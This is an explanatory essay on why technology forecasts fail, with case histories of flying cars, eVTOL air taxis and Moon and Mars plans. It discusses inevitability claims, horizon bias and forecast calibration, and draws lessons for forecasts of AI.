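# Failed technology forecasts, the belief that a technology is inevitable, and what they tell us about forecasts of AI

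## What does it mean to call a future technology inevitable?

A technology forecast is a statement about what people will be able to build, or will commonly use, at some later time. Inventors, company founders, engineers and magazine writers have made such forecasts for well over a century. Some of the best known, such as those of flying cars, cities on the Moon and settlements on Mars, have missed one date after another. Most believers responded by setting a later date, often because they thought the technology was inevitable, meaning that it would arrive sooner or later and only the year was in doubt. People now forecast artificial intelligence (AI) with similar confidence, and the record of older forecasts is one of the few things they can check these new ones against.

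The carmaker Henry Ford left a short statement of the belief. "A combination airplane and motor car is coming," he was by repute still predicting in 1940, and he added: "You may smile. But it will come." Popular Science's *Looking back at Henry Ford’s Flivver* (2001) gives the words only at second hand, so their exact form is uncertain. They run together three claims:

- an existence claim: some day, someone will build a machine that both flies and drives;
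- an adoption claim: by a given date, ordinary people will commonly use one;
- an inevitability claim: the machine will come whatever people decide, so nobody can stop it.

The claim that flying cars would exist was already true in 1940. Waldo Waterman's Arrowbile, an aircraft that could also drive on roads, had flown three years earlier, and others followed after the war. Ford presumably also meant that many people would use them, but Popular Science says they never became nearly as popular as he foresaw. So far, "flying cars are coming" has been true only in the sense that they have existed, not that they have been widely used. People who hear such a sentence mostly take it to mean wide use, and people who defend it later can fall back on existence without noticing that they have changed the claim.

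Surveys mix up these claims too. *Public Perception of AI* (2024) reproduces answers to a 2018 poll by the manufacturer 3M, which asked people in fourteen countries what science would achieve in their lifetime. In the poll, 67% expected a cure for cancer, 51% expected flying cars and 35% expected people to inhabit Mars. The share expecting flying cars ranged from 26% in Germany to 70% in Saudi Arabia. But engineers had flown such machines before most of the respondents were born, so it's hard to know what a "yes" meant, though respondents were probably thinking of a car they could buy.

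The claim that a technology is inevitable differs from the other two. A technology can arrive without having been inevitable, because people could have stopped it and didn't. And if the claim has no date, no amount of waiting can disprove it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how this works for the Singularity, the supposed point at which accelerating technology carries human affairs beyond anything now familiar. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted in 1983 that it would come, and was surer of the outcome than of the technical process that would produce it. That isn't absurd, since one can be surer that a river reaches the sea than of its course, but it does require a reason that doesn't depend on the individual steps. Ten years later Vinge offered several, including the argument that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines.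 The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the weaker claim that the outcome is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, and nobody can guarantee either condition in advance.

People who call a technology inevitable sometimes also predict when it will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls the Singularity our "destiny" and expects it in the mid-2040s. Much earlier, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress has been fast, but it did not become infinite by then.

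Claims that a technology is inevitable also affect how people outside futurism discuss their choices. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach finds that they used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular forms of governance and to cast the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach thinks the pursuit of ever larger general models results from decisions by powerful people at a small number of companies. The testimony can't show what any senator came to believe, but a legislator who accepts that nobody can stop a technology will rarely consider whether to stop it.

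Many claims that a technology is inevitable rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Historians often trace the idea to the American economist Thorstein Veblen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes its definition of the strong form from the political scientist Allan Dafoe and objects that it fails for much of human history, because institutions, interests and meanings help shape which technologies develop and how. Someone can also think a technology is inevitable without being a determinist. For example, they may think flying cars are inevitable because buyers will always want them, which is a reason based on human desires rather than technology's own logic.

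### What a forecast needs before it can fail

A forecast needs a milestone, a date and a probability before anyone can say that it failed. The milestone is an event described clearly enough that one can tell whether it has happened. Whatley and Agar (2025) give the example of the Future Today Institute, a consultancy that predicted in 2022 that synthetic biology would make ageing "a treatable pathology" but gave no timeline. Nothing that happens in 2030 or 2050 could refute that prediction. Its milestone is also vague, since "treatable" might cover something as minor as a cream. By contrast, in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, a writer recalls betting as a child in the 1990s, when humanity's next steps into space seemed "both inevitable and imminent", that a person would reach Mars by 2020. The writer lost the bet, which could be settled because it had a milestone and a year.

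The probability is the part people most often leave out. "It will come" sounds certain, but a speaker who turns out to be wrong can explain that it meant "probably". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) has all three parts in its title, so readers know what to check, when to check it, and how surprised to be if it happens. They still need a definition of "transformative". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

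A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, it should fail to happen one time in five. A set of forecasts can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 90% each and four come true. If the forecasts were independent and the forecaster well calibrated, a score that low would occur roughly once in 7,000 tries. Technology forecasts depend on each other, so such a score would be less rare, but ten forecasts still provide far more evidence than one.

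The forecast horizon is the number of years between the making of a forecast and the date it names. The median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Many surveys report opinion this way, and readers can easily mistake the median date for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the median date is between thirteen and fourteen years ahead. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecast is compared with to judge its chances. For a forecast about flying cars, one might choose all vehicles, all aircraft, or all consumer products that exist as prototypes, and the estimate will depend a good deal on the choice.

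When forecasters leave out these details, whoever checks the forecasts has to supply them. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a review of the "breakthroughs" picked by the magazine MIT Technology Review, used sales of more than $10 billion within ten to fifteen years as a mark of success. This is a demanding test of adoption, and the magazine would have scored much better if the review had tested only whether the technologies existed. The review also considers allowing more time, and notes that a forecast becomes less useful as it looks further than ten years ahead, since its purpose is presumably to help people decide what to fund and study now.

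### What can happen after a miss

When the date passes and the milestone hasn't happened, a forecaster has four main options.

- *Slippage* moves the date and keeps the milestone. Elon Musk's target for a mission to Mars has gone from 2022 to 2024, 2026 and 2028, by Whatley and Agar's count.
- *Substitution* replaces the missed milestone with a different or easier one, as if a company that had promised people on Mars offered a cargo flight instead.
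- *Redefinition* changes what counts as reaching the milestone. Some people now use "flying car" for a personal aircraft that never drives on a road.
- *Abandonment* gives up the goal. Ford dropped his tiny one-seat aeroplane, the "sky flivver", after a crash killed its pilot in 1928.

Substitution and redefinition can look alike from outside, but only redefinition hides the missed milestone. People sometimes give up a project but keep the belief behind it. Ford abandoned the flivver, but if the 1940 remark is genuine, he still held to his forecast twelve years later. Slippage isn't a fault in itself, since a forecaster who learns something ought to change the date.

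None of this happens to a forecast with no date. *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society*, a study of Swedish eldercare, calls what happens instead "the magic leap". People treat a problem as impossible to solve now but certain to be solved in the digital future, so they see today's breakdowns as temporary glitches. When the technology fails, they blame the old people who can't use it or a shortage of resources.

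### Horizon bias

Many people, experts included, expect technologies too early. *How to Think about Progress*, by the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Dan Weijers and the editor Stuart Whatley, proposes a cause called horizon bias, the tendency to think that what we can picture technology doing is close at hand. The name comes from the experience of a long march, where travellers see their destination and think the journey is nearly over.

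In the Project Syndicate interview *Nicholas Agar Says More*, Agar says that people first see an attractive picture of a goal, such as a colony on Mars. Then someone tells them a story of the steps that lead there, with the kind of scientific detail found in hard science fiction, and none of the steps is impossible. From this they conclude that the goal is near.

Even if no step toward a technology is impossible, it doesn't follow that the technology will arrive soon. A plan with ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of working out on time, has only about an 11% chance of doing so as a whole. That estimate is too low if there are ways around a blocked step. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* compares technological development to crossing a foggy forest of connected paths, some of them blocked by immovable boulders. Nobody can see from the edge whether a route through exists.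 This uncertainty should trouble confident optimists as much as it should have troubled the experts who once declared flight and spaceflight impossible.

*Nicholas Agar and Stuart Whatley on the blind spot* argues that the less we know, the more seems possible, because nobody can list the obstacles in a stage of research that hasn't begun. Agar and Whatley think this bias does the most harm in experts, who can describe the early steps convincingly enough to persuade themselves as well as their listeners.

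Selective memory then keeps the habit going. People remember the eradication of smallpox and the Moon landing but mostly forget what promoters promised for inventions that came to nothing. Agar and colleagues compare the public to gamblers in a casino that offers mystery prizes. The gambler imagines a Porsche, wins a free meal in the steak house, forgets the Porsche, and goes back to wait for the next prize. People who judge technology by the successes they remember will overestimate how often its promises come true.

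Agar's own example is the "war on cancer", which President Richard Nixon launched in 1971. People pictured a world without cancer, and the steps towards it seemed clear because new chemotherapies already killed cancer cells and better ones would kill more. According to Agar and colleagues, researchers of the early 1970s expected to defeat the disease within five years. In a 2020 essay for Project Syndicate, Agar explains that killing 99% of cancer cells is unlike killing 99% of an enemy army, because the surviving cells are the ones that resist the drug, and they multiply. A treatment that killed nearly all the cells was therefore still far from a cure.

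The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the 1990s, when Judah Folkman found that certain drugs could cut off the blood supply to tumours. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. Two years later Watson admitted he had been wrong and predicted a cure within another two. Folkman himself claimed only that he could treat cancer in mice. The best-known product of his discovery, by Agar's account, is a very expensive drug that modestly extends some patients' lives.

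How badly the 1971 forecast failed depends on which claim one tests. The book says the chemotherapies barely reduced overall cancer mortality over fifty years, while Agar grants in his essay that there have been "vast improvements" in the statistics since Nixon's time. These remarks are hard to reconcile, though the first is about a class of drugs and the second about cancer in general. Both sources agree that the cure did not come on schedule. Agar leaves open whether it will eventually come, and he hopes that the societies of 2525 will have eliminated cancer and opened hotels on Mars.

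The diagnosis has trouble with the Moon landing, whose planners also had a clear picture of the goal, a sequence of steps and a near date, and were right. Agar replies that they had planned the mission down to the last detail, which Musk has not done for Mars. Detailed planning is a useful thing to look for, but this reply narrows the theory, because a clear picture of the goal now misleads people only when there is little detailed planning behind it. Agar also chose the cancer cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often vivid forecasts succeed. Agar and Whatley concede that someone could cure cancer tomorrow, but they argue that it is unreasonable to expect this, just as it is unreasonable to bid on a mansion because you have bought a lottery ticket, even if the ticket wins.

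The idea of horizon bias comes from philosophers, and nobody appears to have measured it as a psychological effect, though psychologists have measured related effects. In *The Technology Effect*, Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) had 63 students make six investment decisions, each time splitting an imaginary $100,000 between a deposit with a certain 5% return and a stock with an average expected return of 6.5%. The odds were the same each time, but some stocks were in technological industries such as nanotechnology and others were in industries such as restaurants. Students put 43.24% of the money into the technology stocks and 38.65% into the others, and the preference was clear only among those who had seen graphs of strongly rising past prices. In a second sample, 84 students divided a sum among ten industries and gave 60% to the five technological ones, where an even split would have given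 50%.

A further experiment found the effect more likely with unfamiliar technologies, which fits the point about ignorance. Clark and colleagues' explanation is also close to Agar's selective memory, because it holds that successes are dramatic and people lose sight of failures. But the subjects were students, which is a large gap in the evidence for a bias that supposedly does most harm in experts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Optimism for Technology May Bias Financial Decisions* reports the researchers' caution that the work should be repeated with professionals. The experiments also measured optimism about whether a technology will succeed, whereas horizon bias is about when.

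Research on time has the opposite limitation. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (Roy, 2014) reviews evidence that people underestimate how long projects will take, and suggests that the cause may often lie in the task or in other factors unrelated to optimism. Those studies concern the length of projects, which is a different question from when a technology will arrive. A direct test of horizon bias would vary how vividly people read about the steps towards a technology, ask them when it will arrive, and then wait to see who was right. For a cure for cancer or a city on Mars, the wait could be longer than a researcher's lifetime.

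## What was forecast for flying cars, and what happened?

Forecasters have been promising flying cars for so long that nearly all the dates they named have passed. In 1909 Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, predicted that the "aerial motor car" would soon arrive, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* (2025). The people who agreed with him had good reason to, because they had seen trolleys replace horsecars and cars replace bicycles, and family aircraft looked like the next step. Most of them imagined a small aeroplane that a household would own and use like a car, and cared less about whether it could also drive on roads.

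### An aeroplane in every garage

A 1926 Popular Science headline, as GOOD quotes it, ended with "Experts Say We'll All Fly Our Own Machines Soon". That summer Henry Ford unveiled the Flivver, which he hoped would do for aeroplanes what his Model T had done for cars. Its test pilot, Harry Brooks, flew it to work from his parents' house and landed it on golf courses to show how practical it was. On 25 February 1928 he crashed into the sea off Florida. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Crash That Doomed Henry Ford’s Flying Car*, engineers who examined the wreck found a snapped rudder wire, which would have left him unable to steer.

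Ford at first told reporters that the work would go on. Then one night an engineer asked him whether he wanted any more done on the Flivver's engine, and Ford asked what such planes were good for. Historians mostly attribute his retreat from aviation to the Depression and the needs of his car business, so the crash may not have been decisive. The Flivver also had only one seat, so it was a poor substitute for a family car.

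In November 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the US Bureau of Air Commerce, announced a "poor man's airplane" that would cost $700, about as much as a medium-priced car. Aircraft makers thought this absurd, since the metal alone would cost $360. Government lawyers blocked the funds, and Vidal instead ordered five prototypes of an easy-to-fly "safety plane". Reporters who tried Waldo Waterman's entry wrote that a cheap, safe car of the air was no longer just a dream. Waterman developed it into the road-going Arrowbile, which cost $3,000. He stopped production in 1938 after building five, as Quartz recounts.

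The highest forecasts came at the end of the Second World War. A 1945 study by the Saturday Evening Post forecast a postwar fleet of three to fifteen million personal planes. The Civil Aeronautics Administration forecast 400,000 to two million within ten years of the war's end. In one wartime poll, as many as 85% of Air Force pilots said they intended to own a plane.

Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times more than in any earlier year, and Macy's sold them in its New York store. But sales fell by half in 1947 and by half again in 1948, while household appliances kept selling well. According to American Heritage, the personal fleet was still below 100,000 around 1980. Even the low end of the cautious official forecast was more than four times that number, about 25 years after the forecast's target date.

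### Cars with wings

Other inventors kept trying to combine cars and aircraft. Convair, a large aircraft maker, fitted a light plastic-bodied car with a detachable wing and a second engine, and first flew the ConvAirCar on 15 November 1947. Three days later it ran out of fuel and crash-landed near San Diego. Convair flew a second prototype and then cancelled the programme.

Moulton Taylor got further with his Aerocar, which flew in 1949 and received its federal certificate in 1956. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found about half that many. Quartz says he built six, while The Daily Beast's *17 Flying Cars* (2012) says five. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chitty Chitty Bang Bang Gets a Step Closer to Reality* says he sold five, so the sixth may be the prototype.

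The Monitor's 1994 article is mainly about Paul Moller, a Californian engineer whose Skycar would take off vertically and carry four people at 350 miles an hour. Moller had spent 25 years and $35 million on it. He said he could start rolling out Skycars "as early as next year" and needed only another $3.5 million to build six. "Everything's done," he told the paper. He had already said in 1991 that the Skycar could fly within a year, and he kept postponing the date.

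In 2003 the Skycar hovered about 15 feet above the ground for less than a minute, tethered to a crane. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, accused Moller and his company of raising about $5.1 million through a fraudulent share offering. He settled and paid a $50,000 penalty. The Skycar never flew without a tether, and the company went dormant in 2015. The fraud accusation makes Moller's record weak evidence about honest forecasters, though independent engineers believed him too. One at Boeing who had studied the design called it the best he had seen and guessed that a Skycar would sell for $100,000 by about 2010.

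More careful companies also missed their dates. Terrafugia, founded in 2006 by graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first expected to deliver its folding-wing Transition in 2010, then at the end of 2012. It got a US airworthiness certificate in January 2021 and laid off most of its American staff less than four weeks later. The chief executive of AeroMobil, a Slovak company, postponed first deliveries from 2018 to 2020 and then to 2023, the year the company closed for lack of money.

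### Air taxis

From 2016, investors and engineers turned to a different machine, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, known as an eVTOL. In October 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber published a plan for fleets of eVTOLs to carry commuters between rooftops and other fixed sites. The following spring it promised demonstration flights in Dubai and Dallas–Fort Worth in 2020 and paid service in 2023. Uber sold the whole project to the Californian aircraft maker Joby Aviation in December 2020, before any demonstration or paid flights had begun.

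The German company Volocopter planned to carry passengers over Paris during the 2024 Olympics. It didn't get its European certificate in time and made only a few demonstration flights, without paying passengers. It filed for insolvency that December. Lilium, another German company, had promised air taxis in several cities by 2025. It became insolvent in October 2024, and again early in 2025 after a rescue failed.

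Joby is the furthest along of the American companies. In 2021 it expected to carry passengers in 2024. In mid-2026 it still said it was on track to start by the end of the year, according to the title of Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. By November, Joby and its rival Archer Aviation had both moved their start dates to 2027, according to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026).

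Neither company has a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design approval required for routine commercial service. By Joby's own count, it had finished 83% of its share of the fourth of five certification stages by 30 October, and the FAA had finished 78% of its share (Asianet Newsable, *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*, 2026). Joby's $55 million of third-quarter revenue came mainly from Blade, a passenger business it had bought, which carried more than 44,000 people, mostly in conventional helicopters.

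Joby will probably launch its first air taxi service in Dubai. Its 2024 agreement there set the launch for 2026 (Khaleej Times, *UAE flying taxis*, 2026). A Dubai transport official now says the service will "most probably" start in the second quarter of 2027, with two aircraft on one route between the Marina and the international airport (The National, *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, 2026).

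Archer is the official air taxi provider of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. When it announced a landing site in downtown Los Angeles in summer 2026, it brought its aircraft by truck. It made its first piloted flight in the city that November, but Berliner Zeitung's *Flugtaxi über Los Angeles* (2026) reports that the aircraft used a runway. No pilot has yet taken Archer's Midnight aircraft from vertical take-off into forward flight on its wings. Archer's chief executive plans to be its first passenger in 2027, and *Air taxi operator to start demoing flights above LA* (Harjai and Rainey, 2026) reports that passengers that year won't pay.

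The Chinese company EHang has the approvals that Joby and Archer lack. Its EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with 16 rotors and no pilot, holds all four Chinese certificates for such a service. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that EHang had completed more than 5,000 passenger flights in the city of Hefei by September 2026. EHang's August press release, *EH216-S Completes Central Asia's First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026), describes the aircraft as "now commercially operated".

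But EHang still couldn't sell tickets to the public that month. The Chinese business reporter 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, explains that a serious accident in June, involving a piloted light aircraft of a different kind, had made regulators more cautious. They delayed the Hefei approval, and EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. *EHang Aktie* (2026), a German investor analysis from late November, still described paid service in China as slower than hoped. That month EHang flew a passenger 380 metres along a runway in Japan (Africanews, *Japan*, 2026).

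| Forecast | Date named | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular Science, 1926: we will all fly our own machines | "Soon" | Fewer than 100,000 personal aircraft in the US around 1980 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, 1945: at least 400,000 personal planes | About 1955 | Missed by a factor of more than four, even around 1980 |
| Moller, 1991: the Skycar flies | 1992 | One tethered hover in 2003 |
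| Moller, 1994: production starts | 1995 | No production |
| Terrafugia: Transition deliveries | 2010, then 2012 | Certificate in 2021, then mass layoffs |
| AeroMobil: first deliveries | 2018, 2020, 2023 | Closed in 2023 |
| Uber, 2017: paid air taxi flights | 2023 | Sold the unit in 2020 |
| Volocopter: passengers at the Paris Olympics | 2024 | No paying passengers; insolvent |
| Lilium: air taxis in several cities | 2025 | Insolvent |
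| Joby, 2024: launch in Dubai | 2026 | Moved to 2027 |
| Archer, 2025: air taxis at the Los Angeles Olympics | 2028 | Still open |

In five years, Joby's target dates have slipped by about three years, which is a poor record, but its target is now perhaps one year away, down from three. Moller's target was a year away in both 1991 and 1994.

### Why working prototypes did not become transport

Quartz finds one pattern in the flying car failures from 1917 to 2023. The machines worked but didn't satisfy regulators, meeting the rules raised the price, and the lack of buyers then deterred investors. This pattern fits the Transition well but the ConvAirCar less well, and it leaves out several problems with the machines themselves.

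The most basic problem with flying cars is that a car benefits from weight and a wide body, while an aircraft needs to be light. Eugene Vidal's Bureau of Air Commerce ran into this in 1936, when it received an autogyro, an aircraft with an unpowered overhead rotor, that could also drive. The pilot landed it in a Washington park, folded the blades and drove to the Commerce Department. But its cabin was cramped, and it cruised on the road at 25 miles an hour, when a Ford sedan easily did 50. In the air, the clutch, transmission and brakes were dead weight. Anyone who could afford the hybrid could instead buy a separate car and plane that each performed better.

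An aircraft that takes off from a driveway has to hover, and hovering takes a lot of power. A rotor holds a machine up by pushing air downwards. If the air passes through the rotor at speed *v*, it ends up moving at 2*v*, and the upward force is *T* = 2*ρAv*², where *ρ* is the density of the air and *A* is the area the rotors sweep. The power is the force times the speed, *Tv*, so the least power that can keep the machine in the air is

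*P* = √(*T*³ / 2*ρA*).

Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội* (2026) gives the EH216-S a maximum weight of 620 kg, or about 6,080 newtons, and a width of 5.73 metres. If its rotors filled the whole circle of that width, 25.8 square metres, the formula would give about 60 kilowatts for hovering, with air at 1.225 kg per cubic metre. The real figure must be higher, because the rotors leave gaps and real blades waste energy. A family car at a steady motorway speed needs perhaps 15 to 20 kilowatts.

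The formula also explains why a flying car is harder to build than an air taxi. The power needed rises as the rotor area shrinks, and it rises faster than weight. A four-seater of twice the weight, with rotors that fit into the footprint of a large car (about 10 square metres), needs at least 270 kilowatts and blows air downwards at around 160 km an hour. The Monitor compared Moller's Skycar to a Ford Escort with 13 times the power. In the same article, the editor of a magazine on roadable aircraft warned that landing one at home would kill the flowers, though the grass might survive.

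Joby's and Archer's aircraft fly on wings once they are moving, which takes much less power than holding up the same weight with rotors. But the wings make the aircraft heavier and more complicated, and the change from rotors to wings in flight is delicate. Archer's pilots haven't yet made that change.

Noise has a similar cause, since small rotors have to move air fast. Electric aircraft with many slow rotors are quieter than helicopters. In tests with NASA in 2021, Joby measured about 45 decibels on the ground from an aircraft passing 500 metres overhead, which is quieter than ordinary conversation. The aircraft is louder at take-off, though, and nobody has yet measured how people living near a busy landing site would respond to hundreds of flights a day.

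Engineers have also tried to remove the need for piloting skill. Fred Weick left the rudder pedals out of his Ercoupe so that a driver could fly it with a steering wheel. Beginners loved it. But if a gust lifted one wing during landing, the pilot couldn't level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground, and the idea of leaving out the pedals died out. EHang's aircraft has no pilot. Joby and Archer employ professional pilots, and Archer's pilot takes one of the aircraft's five seats.

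Private flying has remained much more dangerous than driving. American private aircraft have had roughly one fatal accident for every 100,000 flight hours. At 130 miles an hour, that is one every 13 million miles. American roads have about one death every 80 million vehicle miles, so a private plane is around six times as likely as a road vehicle to be in a fatal accident per mile. Airliners, with professional crews and strict rules, are far safer than either. Air taxi companies are following that model, which is slow and expensive.

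Finally, flying cars were expensive and of limited use to buyers. The Transition would have cost $350,000 to $400,000 and AeroMobil's car more than €1.2 million, and owners would still have needed a pilot's licence and an airfield.

### Did regulation stop the flying car?

J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, argues instead in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that engineers could have produced a practical flying car decades ago, but politics prevented them. American energy use per person rose for generations, then levelled off in the 1970s. Hall argues that after that, most of the predicted technologies that needed a lot of energy failed to appear, while those that needed little, such as computers and telephones, arrived. He blames the levelling-off on hostility to energy, especially the regulation of nuclear power, and adds that lawsuits and aviation rules crushed the makers of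 small planes.

The investor Peter Thiel had already used the missing flying car as a symbol of the same disappointment. In 2011 his firm, Founders Fund, published a manifesto with the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to the maximum length of a Twitter message at the time. Thiel thinks progress since about 1970 has been fast in computing and slow almost everywhere else, in large part because physical things are heavily regulated.

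Some of the history supports the view that regulation held flying cars back. Taylor's Aerocar took seven years to go from first flight to certification. In the 1970s Ford commissioned a study that put possible Aerocar sales at 25,000 a year, but federal officials disliked the idea of thousands of commuters in the sky, and new road safety rules would have made the car too heavy to fly. In 2026 EHang is waiting for permission, and it says neither demand nor technology is the problem.

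Hall's explanation fits the timing poorly, however. The market for family planes collapsed between 1946 and 1948, a quarter of a century before energy use levelled off, and the Arrowbile had failed before the war. The government was not always an obstacle either. It was the main promoter of the idea in the 1930s, and the FAA later gave Terrafugia exemptions from its weight limits.

Energy prices also look too low to matter for short trips. The EH216-S can fly for at most 25 minutes, which at 60 kilowatts uses 25 kilowatt-hours, or about $4 of electricity at American household prices. Even if it uses twice that much, the electricity costs less than $10, while EHang lists the aircraft at $410,000 abroad. The weight of the batteries limits these aircraft, and cheap nuclear power wouldn't have reduced it. Hall's energy argument is stronger for long, fast journeys, where fuel is a larger share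 of the cost.

Lawsuits are a more plausible cause. American makers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and product liability was one of the costs that rose in between. After Congress limited that liability in 1994, production recovered, but only to around a fifth of its old peak. This suggests that liability hurt the industry and that limiting it wasn't enough. Hall could answer that by then the industry had lost the decades of learning that would have made planes cheap, though nobody can test this. But even in 1978, Americans bought several hundred cars for each new plane.

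The most useful comparison is between US states, because the same federal rules apply in all of them. American Heritage notes that many people in Alaska, Montana, Nevada and Wyoming own a plane and fly it to work or to the shops. These states have few people and long distances to travel. Where a car is practical, most people have chosen the car. Regulation has probably delayed flying cars and made them more expensive, and it is the immediate obstacle for EHang, but it doesn't explain why so few people wanted the flying cars that were legal.

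### From the garage to the vertiport

The machine promised in 1926 was an aircraft that a family would own and fly, and by 1947 it was also meant to drive on roads. The Skycar was meant to take off from a driveway and largely fly itself, but in 1994 Moller's marketing director told a reporter to expect a long transition. Skycars would serve first as air taxis, then fly privately between neighbourhood "vertiports", and only later fly from people's homes. A NASA official told the same reporter that the question was "not 'if'" but "when".

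The companies of 2026 have made the first of those stages their product. Their aircraft don't drive, passengers neither own nor fly them, and they travel only between fixed sites. This is substitution, as defined earlier, and the companies are mostly open about it. But the name "flying car" has survived. CAPA's *Florida DoT, Orlando Airport and Joby Aviation completes second 'flying car' test* (2026) applies it to a flight by a Joby air taxi, which is redefinition. Someone who reads in 2027 that flying cars have arrived in Dubai could easily think the forecasts of 1926 had come true a century late.

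The air taxi service, when it arrives, will be much smaller than the one forecast. The Marina vertiport can handle up to 84,000 passengers a year, or about 230 a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai Marina to DXB in under 10 minutes by air taxi* (2026). The flight will be around 25 minutes shorter than the 35-minute drive, not counting the time it takes to reach the vertiport and board. Helicopters have offered a similar service before. New York Airways began scheduled passenger flights between the city's airports in 1953 and later landed on a Manhattan rooftop. In 1977 an accident there killed five people, and the airline closed two years later.

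## How have the dates for living on the Moon and Mars moved?

Forecasts of life on the Moon and Mars had a stronger basis than forecasts of flying cars, because NASA, the US space agency, had just met a deadline that many people thought impossible. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy called for a landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, and two astronauts landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline. It was natural to expect the next steps to come as quickly.

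In *The Mars Project* (1952), written before anyone had put a satellite in orbit, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun described an expedition of ten ships carrying 70 men. A fleet of 46 ferry rockets would assemble and fuel the ships in Earth orbit over about 950 flights. In Collier's magazine in 1954, he wrote that people would certainly go to Mars but would need "a century or more" to get ready. In 1969, two weeks after the Moon landing, he gave a White House committee a departure date of 12 November 1981. Two ships with nuclear engines, each carrying six astronauts, would reach Mars the following August and return in August 1983. Between these two forecasts he had led the team that built the Saturn V Moon rocket, so he had some reason to be more confident.

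The public was optimistic too. In 1964 an Austrian journalist asked a Vienna travel agency for a seat to the Moon, and the airline Pan Am began taking names for a first flight it expected around 2000. It had issued more than 93,000 "First Moon Flights" Club cards by the time it closed the list in 1971, and it went bankrupt in 1991. Joining was free, so the list is weak evidence of how many people would have paid to go.

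Von Braun was speaking to the Space Task Group, a committee that President Richard Nixon had asked to plan what should follow the Apollo Moon programme. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle, a lunar base and then an expedition to Mars. Its two dated options put the Mars expedition in 1983 and 1986, but the committee recommended only that Americans reach Mars before the end of the century.

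Nixon answered in March 1970 that space spending had to "take [its] proper place within a rigorous system of national priorities". NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings that year, and Nixon approved only one of the report's large projects, the shuttle. He kept Mars as a goal but dropped the date, promising in the same statement that Americans would "eventually send men to explore the planet Mars".

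Money was the immediate reason. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966, three years before the landing, and fell to about 1% by 1975. The budget had depended on the rivalry with the Soviet Union. In a meeting he secretly taped in 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the race justified spending so much. Once the Americans had won the race, that justification was gone. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of the landing, 53% of Americans opposed an attempt to land people on Mars and 39% favoured it. The explosion aboard Apollo 13 in April 1970, which nearly killed three astronauts, gave officials a further reason to stop early.

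Von Braun's schedule therefore failed differently from those of Ford and Moller, who built machines that disappointed them. Nobody ever started building von Braun's Mars ships. His engineering may also have been too optimistic, since no one had kept a crew alive in space for two years, but his assumption that Congress would keep paying failed first.

### The plans of 1989, 2004 and 2010

In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush promised a return to the Moon, "this time, back to stay", and then a journey to Mars. NASA's *Report of the 90-Day Study* (1989) set out a plan to return astronauts to the Moon soon after 2000 and send them to Mars in the 2010s. The plan would have cost about $500 billion over three decades. In May 1990, Bush said that an American flag should stand on Mars by 2019, the fiftieth anniversary of the landing. Congress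 refused nearly all the money he asked for, and President Bill Clinton later dropped the goal.

The end of the Cold War made it still harder to justify such a sum. In *Mars Wars* (2007), a history published by NASA, Thor Hogan blames much of the plan's failure on how the government drew it up. The White House had wanted cheaper alternatives, but the planners offered five versions of one expensive scheme. If Hogan is right, a smaller plan might have survived, though it would still have needed decades of support from a Congress with little interest in it.

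The loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, helped prompt the next plan. The investigators criticised the lack of any clear purpose for sending people into space. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the shuttle and return to the Moon by 2020, with Mars to follow at no stated date. He ended by presenting this future as inevitable, saying that "human beings are headed into the cosmos". Of the $12 billion he assigned to the plan over five years, only $1 billion was new money.

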